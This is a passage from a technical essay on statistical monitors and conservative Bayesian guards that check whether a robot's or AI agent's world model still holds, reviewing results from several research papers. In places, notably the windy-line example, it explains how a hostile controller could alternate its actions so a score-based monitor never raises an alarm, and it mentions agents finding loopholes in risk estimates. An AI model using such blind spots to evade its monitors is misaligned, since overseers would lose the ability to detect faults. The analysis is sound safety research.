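The recent theory mostly maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, for a reason that Shafer takes from the engineer John Kelly. If a bettor reinvests everything, the logarithms of the payoffs add up, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. Maximising expected wealth leads to a much worse monitor. If the true slip rate is 3%, the bettor gets the highest expected payoff by staking everything on a slip at odds of 100 to 1, which triples the expected wealth on each lift. But the first clean lift leaves the bettor with nothing, and there is a 97% chance that the very first lift is clean.

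Growth rates describe long runs, but a safety monitor must raise an alarm before a particular event. Ramdas and Wang construct an extreme example, a bet with an expected log gain of minus infinity that still has about a 99% chance of multiplying the money by more than 100. The bet would be excellent if used once and ruinous if repeated forever. Their example is artificial, but ordinary tests also show a difference between long-run growth and short-run performance.

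*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares how often different tests reject a wrong model within 100 observations with normally distributed noise. The model's mean is 0, and the true mean is 0.3. A conventional test, run once after all 100 observations, rejects the model 91% of the time. A betting test that is given the true mean rejects it by then 79% of the time, and one that must estimate the mean from the data does so 47% of the time. All three tests allow a 5% false-alarm rate.

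Koning and van Meer show that a bettor can recover the lost power. The bettor chooses any fixed test at observation N and, after each observation, calculates the probability that the test will eventually reject, under the model and given the data so far. This probability is a martingale that starts at α, so it can be rescaled to serve as the bettor's wealth. At observation N it gives the same result as the original test. In one of their simulated runs, it had passed 99.9% after 77 observations. A monitor could also raise an alarm earlier, when the probability passes some level γ below 1. Koning and van Meer trace this rule to Lan and colleagues, who showed in 1982 that it keeps the false-alarm rate below α/γ. With α at 5% and γ at 90%, the bound is 5.6%.

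The improvement depends on choosing N in advance. A test designed for 100 observations has most of its power near observation 100, so it may help little if the harm comes at observation 30. Choosing N well requires an estimate of how long the world can differ from the model before anyone gets hurt, and neither the model nor the bets provide that estimate.

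## Do conservative priors remove the assumption?

A monitor raises an alarm only after evidence against the world model has built up. A system with a conservative prior can refuse an action before anything has gone wrong. The designer lists many ways the world could be and gives each a starting weight, and the system updates these weights as data come in. Before every action, the system works out what the action would do in the worst world that is still plausible given the data. This gives it a chance of preventing harm in late deviations, the worlds that match the model until the moment of harm.

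### Acting on the worst surviving model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied this idea to a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to collect reward. The learner starts with a prior over a countable list of world models. At each step it selects the models with the highest current weights until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A learner this cautious rarely tries anything new, so it sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, either a person or a controller the designers already trust. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

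Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. A program with limited time and memory must be able to recognise the event from the history so far and the proposed action, but nobody has to describe the event to the learner. The probability that the learner ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c depends on the event.

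The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Until then, the two predict every observation equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights, c. As long as the copy stays among the top models, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner either does something else or asks the mentor. The copy is a late deviation, so the proof relies on the same property that defeats every monitor.

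Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same idea to guard an agent that someone else has built. Each model on the list predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the guard blocks the action if any plausible model's prediction is too high. They compare the list to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote can go wrong because that member may be in the minority. Listening to the most alarmed member is safe, but some members have theories that fit the data badly. The guard needs a rule for excluding those members that is unlikely to exclude the one who is right.

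### How far can the truth's weight fall?

Misleading data can lower the weight of the true model, but probably not by much. The proof applies Ville's inequality, which limits the false alarms of a betting monitor, to whichever law is true:

- Divide 1 by the truth's current weight. The result is 1 plus the odds on each of the other models against the truth, added up.
- The odds on another model are its prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, the probability it gave the data divided by the probability the truth gave them.
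- That ratio is the wealth of a gambler who bets on the other model at odds the truth calls fair. When the truth generates the data, this wealth does not grow on average.
- The inverse of the truth's weight therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/d times its starting value is at most d.

So with probability at least 1 − d, the true model's weight never falls below d × w. This holds even if the observations depend on one another and on the system's own actions, which is more dependence than the theorems about universal tests allow.

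Bengio and colleagues, who take this result from earlier work by Cohen and others, also show that no higher floor holds in general. Suppose the first observation has probability d under the truth but is certain under a rival, and the two models agree about everything afterwards. With probability d, that observation occurs and a truth with a small prior weight drops to about d times that weight, which no later data can restore.

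Suppose the designer wants d to be 0.1% and believes the true model has a prior weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The guard then has to keep every model whose weight is above 0.001 × 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a billion. Cohen and Hutter's bound is stricter because it also requires keeping the imaginary copy. If the copy has 2⁻¹⁰ of the true model's weight, a d of 0.1% requires 1 − β to be about one in a trillion.

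In return, the designer gets a bound that none of the monitors could provide. Say the guard blocks every action whose worst-case probability of harm exceeds C. Then over n actions, the probability that an allowed action causes harm is at most

d + n × C,

to which the designer has to add the fallback's own risk. This single bound holds for every world on the list whose weight is at least w, including late deviations. But the weights add up to 1, so at most 1/w worlds can qualify. With w at 2⁻²⁰, that is about a million complete descriptions of the world.

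### What a floor of one in a billion does to usefulness

Suppose the warehouse robot's guard keeps models with weights as low as one in a billion, and two models hold nearly all the weight. The ordinary model has 90%, and in it the gripper slips on 1% of lifts and injuries are extremely rare. The other has 10%, and in it a bad film raises the slip rate to 3% and one lift in 1,000 hurts someone. The owner tolerates one injury in 100,000 lifts.

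If the film is fine, each lift yields about 0.0092 units of evidence against the second model, and that model's weight takes about 2,000 lifts to fall to one in a billion. Until then, the guard blocks all of the robot's lifts, so a mentor has to make those 2,000 lifts to produce the data. That is a reasonable number for a warehouse.

Late deviations make the guard block far more lifts, because harmless lifts are no evidence against them. Suppose the prior gives half its weight to the ordinary model and divides the other half equally among late deviations, one for each of the next 500 million lifts. Each starts at one in a billion, just above the floor, and stays there until its date has passed. On every lift, some remaining model predicts certain disaster, so the guard blocks all 500 million. If the weights instead fall off with the date t as 1/(t(t + 1)), the guard blocks about the first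 32,400 lifts, or a month's work at 1,000 lifts a day. After that it allows lifting, because the remaining late deviations are too improbable to keep.

No guard can avoid this tradeoff, because the record before the fatal lift has the same distribution in the ordinary world as in the world with the late deviation. A guard that blocks the fatal lift 99.9% of the time must therefore block the same lift 99.9% of the time in the ordinary world, where it is harmless. The conservative prior covers late deviations only by giving up the low false-alarm rate assumed in Premise 3 of the relocation argument.

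Cohen and Hutter partly address this problem by suggesting that the mentor act for the first N steps and that the resulting posterior become the new prior, which could make w "quite large" in practice. If w rose to one half, the guard could drop any model with a weight below 0.05%. This works if the true model predicted better than its rivals during those N steps. If the true model matches the ordinary one during those steps and deviates only later, the mentor's demonstration doesn't change their relative weights, so the new floor may exclude the true model.

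They also argue, informally, that caution need not make a learner useless. People often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% likely, and a learner with β at 99% could exploit those patterns. This is plausible, but a β of 99% is far from the one-in-a-trillion margin in the calculation above. Their performance result holds only in the limit, so it gives no date by which the learner matches its mentor. They point out that general bounds on lost reward are impossible in worlds with traps that the learner cannot escape.

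Bengio and colleagues tested a guard of this kind in a small simulated game. The player chooses among ten actions over at most 25 steps, and the average reward of each action depends on a hidden string of ten bits. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. The guard starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings, and a setting, α, determines how much weight a string needs for the guard to consider it. Across 10,000 games, the guard blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward, while with α close to one it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

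At intermediate settings, the guard performed about as well as a simpler one that averages the predictions of all the models, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Those settings also have little theoretical support, because the true world's prior weight is 1/1,024 and the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At high settings, the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The game is an easy case because it has only 1,024 possible worlds and the guard's list of models includes them all.

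A prior can also cover harm that never appears in the data, which a monitor cannot do. In the earlier example, a film sheds fibres that damage workers' lungs years later. A model on the list can predict that damage even though the robot's sensors never record it, and the guard will act on the prediction. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about tampering. One model predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the system records harm. Their predictions match as long as the recording works, so a guard with a low enough floor keeps both models and can treat the first act of tampering as harmful. But in both cases, if the alarming model is false, the data can never refute it, so the guard may block harmless actions forever.

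### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Few engineers could justify a prior weight for each of a million worlds. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only the beliefs they can support, and the method finds the prior that satisfies those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. Researchers developed it for systems such as nuclear reactor protection software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists solved cases going back to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011.

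Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to self-driving cars. Suppose the only belief is that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ, and the claim to establish is that the rate is at most p, which is larger than ε. Then the worst prior has just two points. If n tests produce no failures, it puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Any higher rate would be easier for the tests to expose. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

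θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. The claim to be supported is that it fails in at most one in 1,000. By the formula above, 200 scenarios without a failure raise the assessor's confidence in that claim from 80% to 82.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 such scenarios, and 99% takes about 3,560. Much of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior. As ε approaches p, the two points of the worst prior become indistinguishable, and testing adds almost nothing to the 80%.

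The formula assumes a "finalised" vehicle in an unchanging environment, with the same probability of failure on every mile, independent of the other miles. Zhao and colleagues call this a first approximation. The worst case therefore covers every constant failure rate that fits the assessor's beliefs. It does not cover a rate that changes, as it would if the car became dangerous next winter.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues relax the assumption for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They add a belief that, with 90% probability, summer is no more dangerous than winter, and justify it by a fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence they report is 84.4% without winter data and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios.

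These figures appear too high for the beliefs as stated. With no winter data, the calculation reduces to the one for a single season, which gives 82.7%. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios, the following prior satisfies every stated belief and gives 84.7%:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
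| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |

So the winter record adds at most two percentage points. Under the same prior, 10,000 clean winter scenarios would lower the assessor's confidence from 80% to under 76%, because a perfect winter record fits best with the second row, where winter is harmless and summer is not. Nobody believes this table, but it is consistent with everything the assessor stated. The assessor has replaced the assumption that conditions stay the same with a 90% belief about how they change, and the worst prior puts the remaining 10% where it lowers confidence most.

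Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model, so a prior that is cautious about one claim can be optimistic about another. They also report that small departures from independence can have a large effect. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. If the 200 summer scenarios came in batches of ten that always succeed or fail together, they would count as only 20, and the confidence would fall from 82.7% to 80.3%.

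Assessors can also make smaller claims and extend them step by step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an aircraft type that may fly hundreds of millions of times but makes only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The tests cannot support a claim about the fleet's lifetime, but they can support one about its first six months. The record from those months then supports a claim about the next six.

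For example, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the software has no faults. After 1,000 failure-free flights, the worst-case probability that the next 1,000 are also failure-free is 97.4%. For the next million flights it is 90.1%, barely above the original 90%. Extending the prediction step by step makes good use of the data, but each step assumes that the coming months will resemble the last ones.

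### Sets of probabilities

The set of all priors that fit the assessor's beliefs is a *credal set*. Theories of imprecise probability represent uncertainty with such sets, so an event has a lowest and a highest probability instead of one number. According to Salako and Muhammad, robust Bayesian methods use the gap between the two to measure how much the choice of prior matters, while conservative inference checks only whether the worst value is acceptable. The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues already contain sets of laws for much the same reason.

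A larger set of priors is more likely to include one that gives the truth enough weight, but it also leads to weaker conclusions. If the set contains every prior, it includes some that give zero probability to the system being safe. No amount of clean operation can raise a probability of zero, so the lowest probability of safety across the set stays at zero. The designer has to exclude some priors to learn anything from the data.

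### What every prior leaves out

In 1963, long before anyone proposed these guards, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more general objection. He argued that a universal learning machine, a mechanical rule that could learn any pattern, is impossible. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines his argument, which uses the construction that defeats every computable betting rule. If a program can calculate the prior's predictions, a second program can always output the bit that the prior considers less likely.

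The prior gives the first n bits of this sequence a probability of at most about 2⁻ⁿ. If the second program's world had a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the prior would have to give those bits a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰ for every n, which is impossible after about 21 bits. Any other positive weight leads to the same conflict at some length, so that world must have a weight of zero. The guard's theorem doesn't cover worlds with zero weight.

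Passive surroundings, such as a warehouse, are unlikely to produce events chosen to contradict a robot's predictions. The risk is greater when the guard supervises a capable agent, and Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems the danger that the agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

Another reply is to use a prior that no program can calculate. Cohen and Hutter point to the set of all world models that a program can approximate from below, which they consider large enough to make the assumption harmless. Solomonoff and Levin took this approach, and its betting version is among the universal tests discussed earlier. Putnam's construction does not work directly against this prior, because the second program cannot calculate the prior's predictions. But a sequence built from ever better approximations to those predictions still defeats the prior, and that sequence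 is not in the set. Sterkenburg concludes that the proposal escapes Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. Any guard that engineers could run would have to use a computable approximation, to which the original argument applies.

Convergence theorems imply that a Bayesian is certain, before seeing any data, of eventually reaching the truth. Gordon Belot objects to this certainty in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He considers someone who sees a sequence of bits one at a time and tries to judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. For any Bayesian in this position, he finds a rich infinite family of sequences that would prevent convergence to the truth. The Bayesian must give that whole family a probability of zero, and Belot regards this requirement as a kind of arrogance.

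Belot's point applies to the guard only in part. Bengio and colleagues also start from a convergence theorem that allows exceptions of prior probability zero, but their list of models is countable, so no model with positive weight can be an exception. With independent data, the posterior converges to any true model on the list. Belot's point casts doubt on the designer's earlier decision that the true model is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it is missing, using a fair coin and a prior that allows only two coins, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings from near-certainty in one wrong coin to near-certainty in the other, infinitely often.

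Some defenders of Bayesianism answer that the conditions behind Belot's criticism themselves require extreme prior opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. Cisewski and colleagues give a prominent version of this defence. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) reply that Cisewski and colleagues attack conditions Belot does not endorse, and they offer a stronger version of his argument.

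Others give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A Bayesian without this rule can doubt that the evidence will lead to the truth. They could also be 10% sure that a late deviation will happen on some lift while giving every particular lift a probability of zero. That may be a more honest description of ignorance, but it doesn't help the guard, because the floor on the truth's weight is d × w, and w is zero for each lift.

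### The weight the designer has to supply

The guarantee from taking the worst case over surviving models therefore requires the true model to be on the list, with a weight of at least the w for which the designer set the floor. Moderately overestimating w weakens the guarantee but doesn't destroy it. Suppose the designer sets the floor for a weight of 2⁻²⁰, but the true model has a weight of 2⁻²⁵. The chance that the guard ever drops the true model is then at most 3.2% instead of 0.1%. At 2⁻³⁰ the bound exceeds 100% and no longer gives any guarantee.

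Conservative Bayesian inference needs far fewer numbers, but the assessor must still be right to place 80% probability on a low failure rate, and the method treats a constant rate with independent failures as certain. With a set of priors, only one has to give the truth enough weight, but the guard must then act on whichever prior in the set implies the greatest danger.

Whether a weight is reasonable depends on the kind of error. Records from other warehouses can support a weight for a film that makes grippers slip more often. For a late deviation, the robot's own record is no evidence for or against a weight, so the weight has to be based on other evidence, such as tests of how the film's seams fail.

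## What have monitors that were built or tested assumed, caught and missed?

The warehouse robot is an invented example, so its numbers show only what a monitor could do in a fully specified world. Several research groups have built monitors for world models and run them, mostly in simulation. Each group had to decide what its monitor would observe and what to assume.

### Monitors derived from the safety proof

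*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives a monitor from a safety proof, without using statistics. Its running example is an aircraft that must avoid another one flying in a straight line. The pilot can fly straight or circle, and the model permits each manoeuvre only when the relative positions of the two aircraft make it safe. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, excludes a collision, and stays true through every step the model allows.

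A monitor that checked only the safety property, such as one foot of clearance between two cars, might raise an alarm when a collision was already unavoidable. The monitor therefore checks whether the model could have produced each measurement from the previous one. If a quantity can only increase in the model, a reading of 3 followed by 2 raises an alarm. A proof tool works out the conditions to check in advance, so the running system only has to do arithmetic.

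Passing the check proves that the invariant still holds, so the system is safe at that moment and stays safe as long as the physics follows the model. The monitor raises no false alarms, because it reacts only to readings that the model rules out. Its designer does not have to name any alternatives to the model.

The guarantee still needs assumptions, including that the real system changes only the quantities that the model allows to change and that every sensor reading lies within a known distance of the true value. With imperfect sensors, the monitor checks whether some possible true values would explain the readings, and the controller has to preserve the invariant for every possible value.

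Allowing for sensor error can hide a gradual drift. Suppose the model says that the other aircraft's speed is constant, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1. Two consecutive readings can then differ by up to 0.2. If the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, every consecutive pair passes, although no constant speed explains all four. Mitsch and Platzer show that a monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss such a drift, and they add a version that keeps a running interval of possible true speeds. Here the interval shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6 and then to exactly 0.6. The fourth reading leaves it empty, and the monitor raises an alarm.

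The guarantee after an alarm depends on what went wrong. If the controller chose an unsafe action, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the actuators, and the guarantee still holds. If the physics departed from the model, the monitor can detect the departure only through its effects. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system can recover if the fallback steps in at the start of the violation and the physics then follows the model. But a real fallback can start only after the bad reading, and the alarm is evidence that the physics is not following the model. So the proof does not bound the fallback's risk, η, for worlds outside the model.

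Deviations can also occur between measurements. A satisfied check establishes the invariant at the time of the measurement, but safety then depends on the model until the next measurement. Faster sampling shortens this interval but doesn't remove it.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A single measurement often can't show whether a proof's assumptions hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verified neural-network controllers under explicit assumptions about the starting state, the dynamics and the sensor noise. They gave each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, then combined the monitors' outputs, for example by multiplying them, into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

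An assumption is *sufficient* in their terms if the verifier can prove safety from it. It is *safety-relevant* up to a bound e if the system stays safe at most a fraction e of the time when the assumption fails. The world model is likewise safety-relevant up to a bound if safe behaviour that it does not include occurs at most that fraction of the time. If the bounds are e₁ for the model and e₂ for the assumption, the system stays safe after the assumption fails with probability at most e₁ + e₂. With both bounds at 10%, a real violation would lead to failure at least 80% of the time.

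This theorem is unusual because it concerns worlds the proof does not cover. A very cautious proof may exclude many harmless situations, and a monitor of its assumptions would then raise alarms constantly. Safety relevance makes an alarm a sign of danger, but the bounds e₁ and e₂ are claims about the world that the verifier cannot check.

Ruchkin and colleagues also show that the combined confidence differs from the true chance of safety, on average, by at most e₁ + e₂ plus the monitor's average error in judging the assumptions. Limiting overconfidence is easier and requires only that the system is safe whenever the assumption holds. In that case, a monitor that does not overstate the probability of the assumption does not overstate the probability of safety either.

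One case study is a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes the less steep of two possible hills and a favourable combination of starting position and sensor noise. The other case study is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, in a simulator that gives it a 33% chance of a stuck fin. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time, so safety depended heavily on the assumptions.

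The combined monitors predicted failures better than the separate monitors did. One measure is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%. For the car, the two separate monitors scored 70% and 67%, and their product scored 78%. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 80% and 66%, and their product scored 82%.

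The product was still overconfident. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped its outputs into ten bands, the worst band overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Recalibrating the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence removed the problem for the underwater vehicle but barely changed the worst band for the car. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more, where overconfidence is most dangerous.

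Calibrating these monitors requires sample runs labelled with whether the assumption held. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated on half of their simulated data and tested on the other half, so failures were about equally common in both. If fins jammed in half of all real missions instead of a third, the monitor could be overconfident even if its sensors and program stayed the same. Their theorems for combined monitors also assume that violations of the two assumptions are independent, given the combined confidence.

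### Betting against a set of models

Betting monitors do not need calibration data for their false-alarm guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of them covered here. Its monitors check observations against a *robust model*, which gives a set of possible laws for the next observation after each history, as the warehouse model did by allowing any slip rate up to 2%. For example, the set might contain every law under which a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. The world agrees with the model if its actual law is in the set after every history, even if it is a different member each time.

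The designer of such a monitor makes four choices:

- the *features*, meaning which facts about the past the monitor uses;
- the *parameterisation*, a formula with adjustable numbers that turns the features into a weight for each possible next observation;
- the *bet construction*, which turns the weights into a bet that is fair, or unfavourable, under every law in the set;
- the *learning* method, which adjusts the numbers as data come in.

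Only the bet construction affects the false-alarm rate, and it produces a valid bet even if the weights come from a badly trained neural network. The other three choices determine which errors the monitor can detect.

Kurečka and colleagues prove a result for sets of laws that are polytopes, shapes with flat sides such as those defined by probability intervals. For any monitor, there is a betting monitor with the same false-alarm rate that raises an alarm no later on every record the model allows. The proof requires that the world can switch between laws in the set at any time. The earlier model, which assumes only that the order of observations does not matter, does not allow this. The proof builds the betting monitor from the monitor it matches, so, as with Clerico's theorem, the designer still has to choose what to bet on.

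### The wind that one monitor could not see

A simple example shows how much the features matter. An agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. According to the model, it moves in the intended direction with a probability of 65% to 85% and otherwise slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%, both outside the model's range.

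Suppose the agent tries to go left 90% of the time. The closest the model can come to the true 55% is 65%, so each attempt to go left yields about 0.021 units of evidence. Each attempt to go right yields about 0.051 units, because 95% and 85% are easier to tell apart than 55% and 65%. The average is about 0.024 units per step. An alarm at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires ln 20, or about 3.0, units, so the best possible monitor should need about 124 steps. Kurečka and colleagues found that a monitor given the true wind took about 130 steps, and they compared it with three monitors that were not given it.

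| What the bets depend on | Average steps with the best fixed bet | Average steps when the monitor has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cell, action and next cell, with separate estimates for each | not reported | 2,100 |
| Only the probability that the model gave to each outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| The probability and the agent's position | 175 | 350 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to detect the wind in each cell individually, although the wind is the same everywhere. The monitor that uses positions can pool evidence from all cells. In terms of the relocation argument, its designer has guessed that errors will be related to location.

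The monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities is a version of one that Henzinger and others designed to score a model's forecasts. It registers only whether the more likely or the less likely outcome occurred, not whether that outcome was left or right. It eventually detects the wind because the less likely outcome happens too often when the agent mostly goes left.

If the agent instead goes left and right equally often, its moves succeed 75% of the time (the average of 95% and 55%), which is exactly the middle of the model's range. The scores then have the same distribution as they would in a world that matches the model. By the ceiling on power, any monitor that uses only those scores has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm, however long it runs. The wind is a large, constant error that is visible in the raw data, but this monitor's features leave out the information needed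 to detect it.

The agent's behaviour therefore affects the monitor's power. In the same wind, the same monitor raises an alarm after about 1,200 steps if the agent usually goes left, but almost certainly never does if the agent alternates at random. A faulty or hostile controller could alternate this way, and the recorded scores would look normal.

### How many errors did the monitors detect?

Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that computes its weights from a simple linear formula and divides its starting wealth among many versions of that formula. They prove that its log wealth falls behind that of the best single version by at most an amount that grows logarithmically with time. The bound is loose over short runs. With three features whose values are at most 1, the bound on this gap is at least 31 after 10,000 steps, ten times the log wealth needed for an alarm.

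The tested program uses 300 randomly drawn versions in place of the theorem's infinite mixture. Its log wealth is at most ln 300, or about 5.7, below that of the best version.

The experiments covered 925 cases in 23 simulated environments. Eighteen environments are standard test problems for verification software, such as a protocol for resending lost messages, and five are windy grids or lines. In the standard problems, the model is a distorted copy of the true system, made for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities or adding noise to them. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

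In the 148 cases where the model was right or its set contained the true law, every monitor stayed below the 5% limit, as the theory predicts.

Kurečka and colleagues judged detection against an "oracle", a betting monitor that is given the true law and so always places the best long-run bet. The oracle raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of these, the one based on forecast scores missed 15.8%, and the one with separate estimates for each transition missed 21.5%.

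These percentages leave out the errors that the oracle missed. It raised no alarm in about 10% of the 233,100 runs from the 777 cases with a real error. If the other monitors also missed the error in all of those runs, their total miss rates within 10,000 steps were about 14%, 24% and 29%. A better bet could not have prevented most of the oracle's misses, because too little evidence had accumulated by the end of the run.

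The windy environments were much harder for the general-purpose monitors. There the oracle raised an alarm in 7,220 runs. A monitor that also used the agent's coordinates caught nearly twice as many of these runs as the same design without coordinates, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor and 5.6 times as many as the monitor with separate estimates. So the score-based monitor caught at most a third of the runs, and the monitor with separate estimates at most 18%. Kurečka and colleagues observe that the monitor with separate estimates can in principle detect any error, but in practice fails unless the agent keeps returning to the same few states.

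The successful monitor benefited from its designers' knowledge that the error was a wind. In the windy line, the true probability differs from the model's prediction by 0.2 times the direction of the move, so a monitor with coordinates can place almost exactly the right bet. Coordinates would have been much less useful if the error had depended on something else, such as the time of day or the agent's speed.

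The choice of bet construction made a smaller difference. The simpler construction scales the weights down until no distribution in the model makes the bet favourable. The other treats the weights as a probability distribution and returns the ratio of that distribution to the closest one in the model. If the model already allows the distribution that the weights describe, this second bet returns 1 whatever happens, so the monitor loses nothing. The second bet made the score-based monitor faster in 77% of runs and slower in 5%, although the simpler one raised an alarm in more runs. For the linear monitor, the two versions were nearly identical.

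The experiments were also easy in some ways. Each error was present from the first step, although in theory the monitors can handle changes during a run. None of the distorted models ruled out anything that could really happen. No harm occurs in these environments, so the figures measure statistical power within 10,000 steps and do not include a miss rate.

### Testing the proof's condition instead of the whole model

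A world model can be wrong in many harmless ways, so *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) monitors only the part of the model that the proof needs. A supermartingale certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. On average, that number must fall by a stated amount at each step, or at least not rise too much. If this condition holds wherever it is required, a theorem guarantees that the system reaches its target or stays safe.

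In one example, a robot climbs a hill and the certificate is its distance from the target. Each step takes the robot 0.01 closer with 75% probability and 0.01 further away with 25% probability, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor bets that the average fall is smaller than this. Its wealth grows when the robot moves away from the target and shrinks when the robot moves closer.

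If a slope raises the chance of slipping to 35% at its steepest point, the robot still advances there by 0.003 per step on average. It will probably reach the target, but an alarm would be correct because the certificate's condition has failed. The certificate is sufficient in the sense of Ruchkin and colleagues, but a small violation of it isn't very relevant to safety.

The false-alarm guarantee also depends on an assumption about the real system. Before each observation, the monitor needs a correct limit on how far the certificate's value could fall in one step, adjusted for the fall that the proof allows. For the robot, this means knowing that no step takes it more than 0.01 forward. If the limit is wrong, the monitor's wealth could become negative, and the proof of the false-alarm rate no longer applies.

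Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a result about detection. Each step receives a score, scaled so that it is at least −1 and has an average of zero or less when the condition holds. Suppose that the average score is at least ε on every one of N consecutive steps, that no score is above 1, and that one of the monitor's strategies has wealth ρ at the start of these steps and stakes a constant fraction ε/2. Then the monitor raises an alarm within those steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

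N ≥ (8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ)),

where δ is the false-alarm rate. With δ and γ at 5% and ρ at 1, a violation with ε = 0.1 needs about 4,800 steps and one with ε = 0.01 needs about 480,000. The covered alternatives are therefore violations that are large enough, last long enough and continue without interruption. A late deviation has no such period before the harm.

The experiments cover less favourable conditions. The three versions of the monitor use past scores to learn how much to stake. One weights all past scores equally, another favours recent scores, and the third favours scores from nearby states. The results below are from 50 runs in each setting, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

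| Change to the system | Typical share of steps that violate the condition | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, recent scores | Alarms, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
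| Controller's input weakened by 5% | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Controller's input weakened by 20% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some states but holds on average over the run. The monitors that do not distinguish between states measure only the average, so they miss these failures, much as the score-based monitor could not detect the wind. Favouring nearby states solves this problem when the violation is local and the system returns to the same region often enough.

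It does not help when the violation is small. Weakening the controller by 5% breaks the condition on every step, yet each monitor missed the violation in more than half of the runs. Weakening the controller by 20% led to an alarm in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. The detection theorem would require about 33,000 observations for a violation of that average size on every step, so it is very conservative.

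No single way of weighting past scores was best. In a test with a temporary violation, the versions that favoured nearby states or weighted all scores equally usually missed it. Five other versions favoured recent scores, each over a different time span, and only the one with the middle span detected the violation in more than half of the runs. Dividing the wealth equally among the five also worked, with a median delay of 914 observations, compared with 766 for the middle version alone. As with universal tests, dividing the wealth protects against choosing the wrong time span, but only among the spans that the designer included.

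### Different gaps in each design

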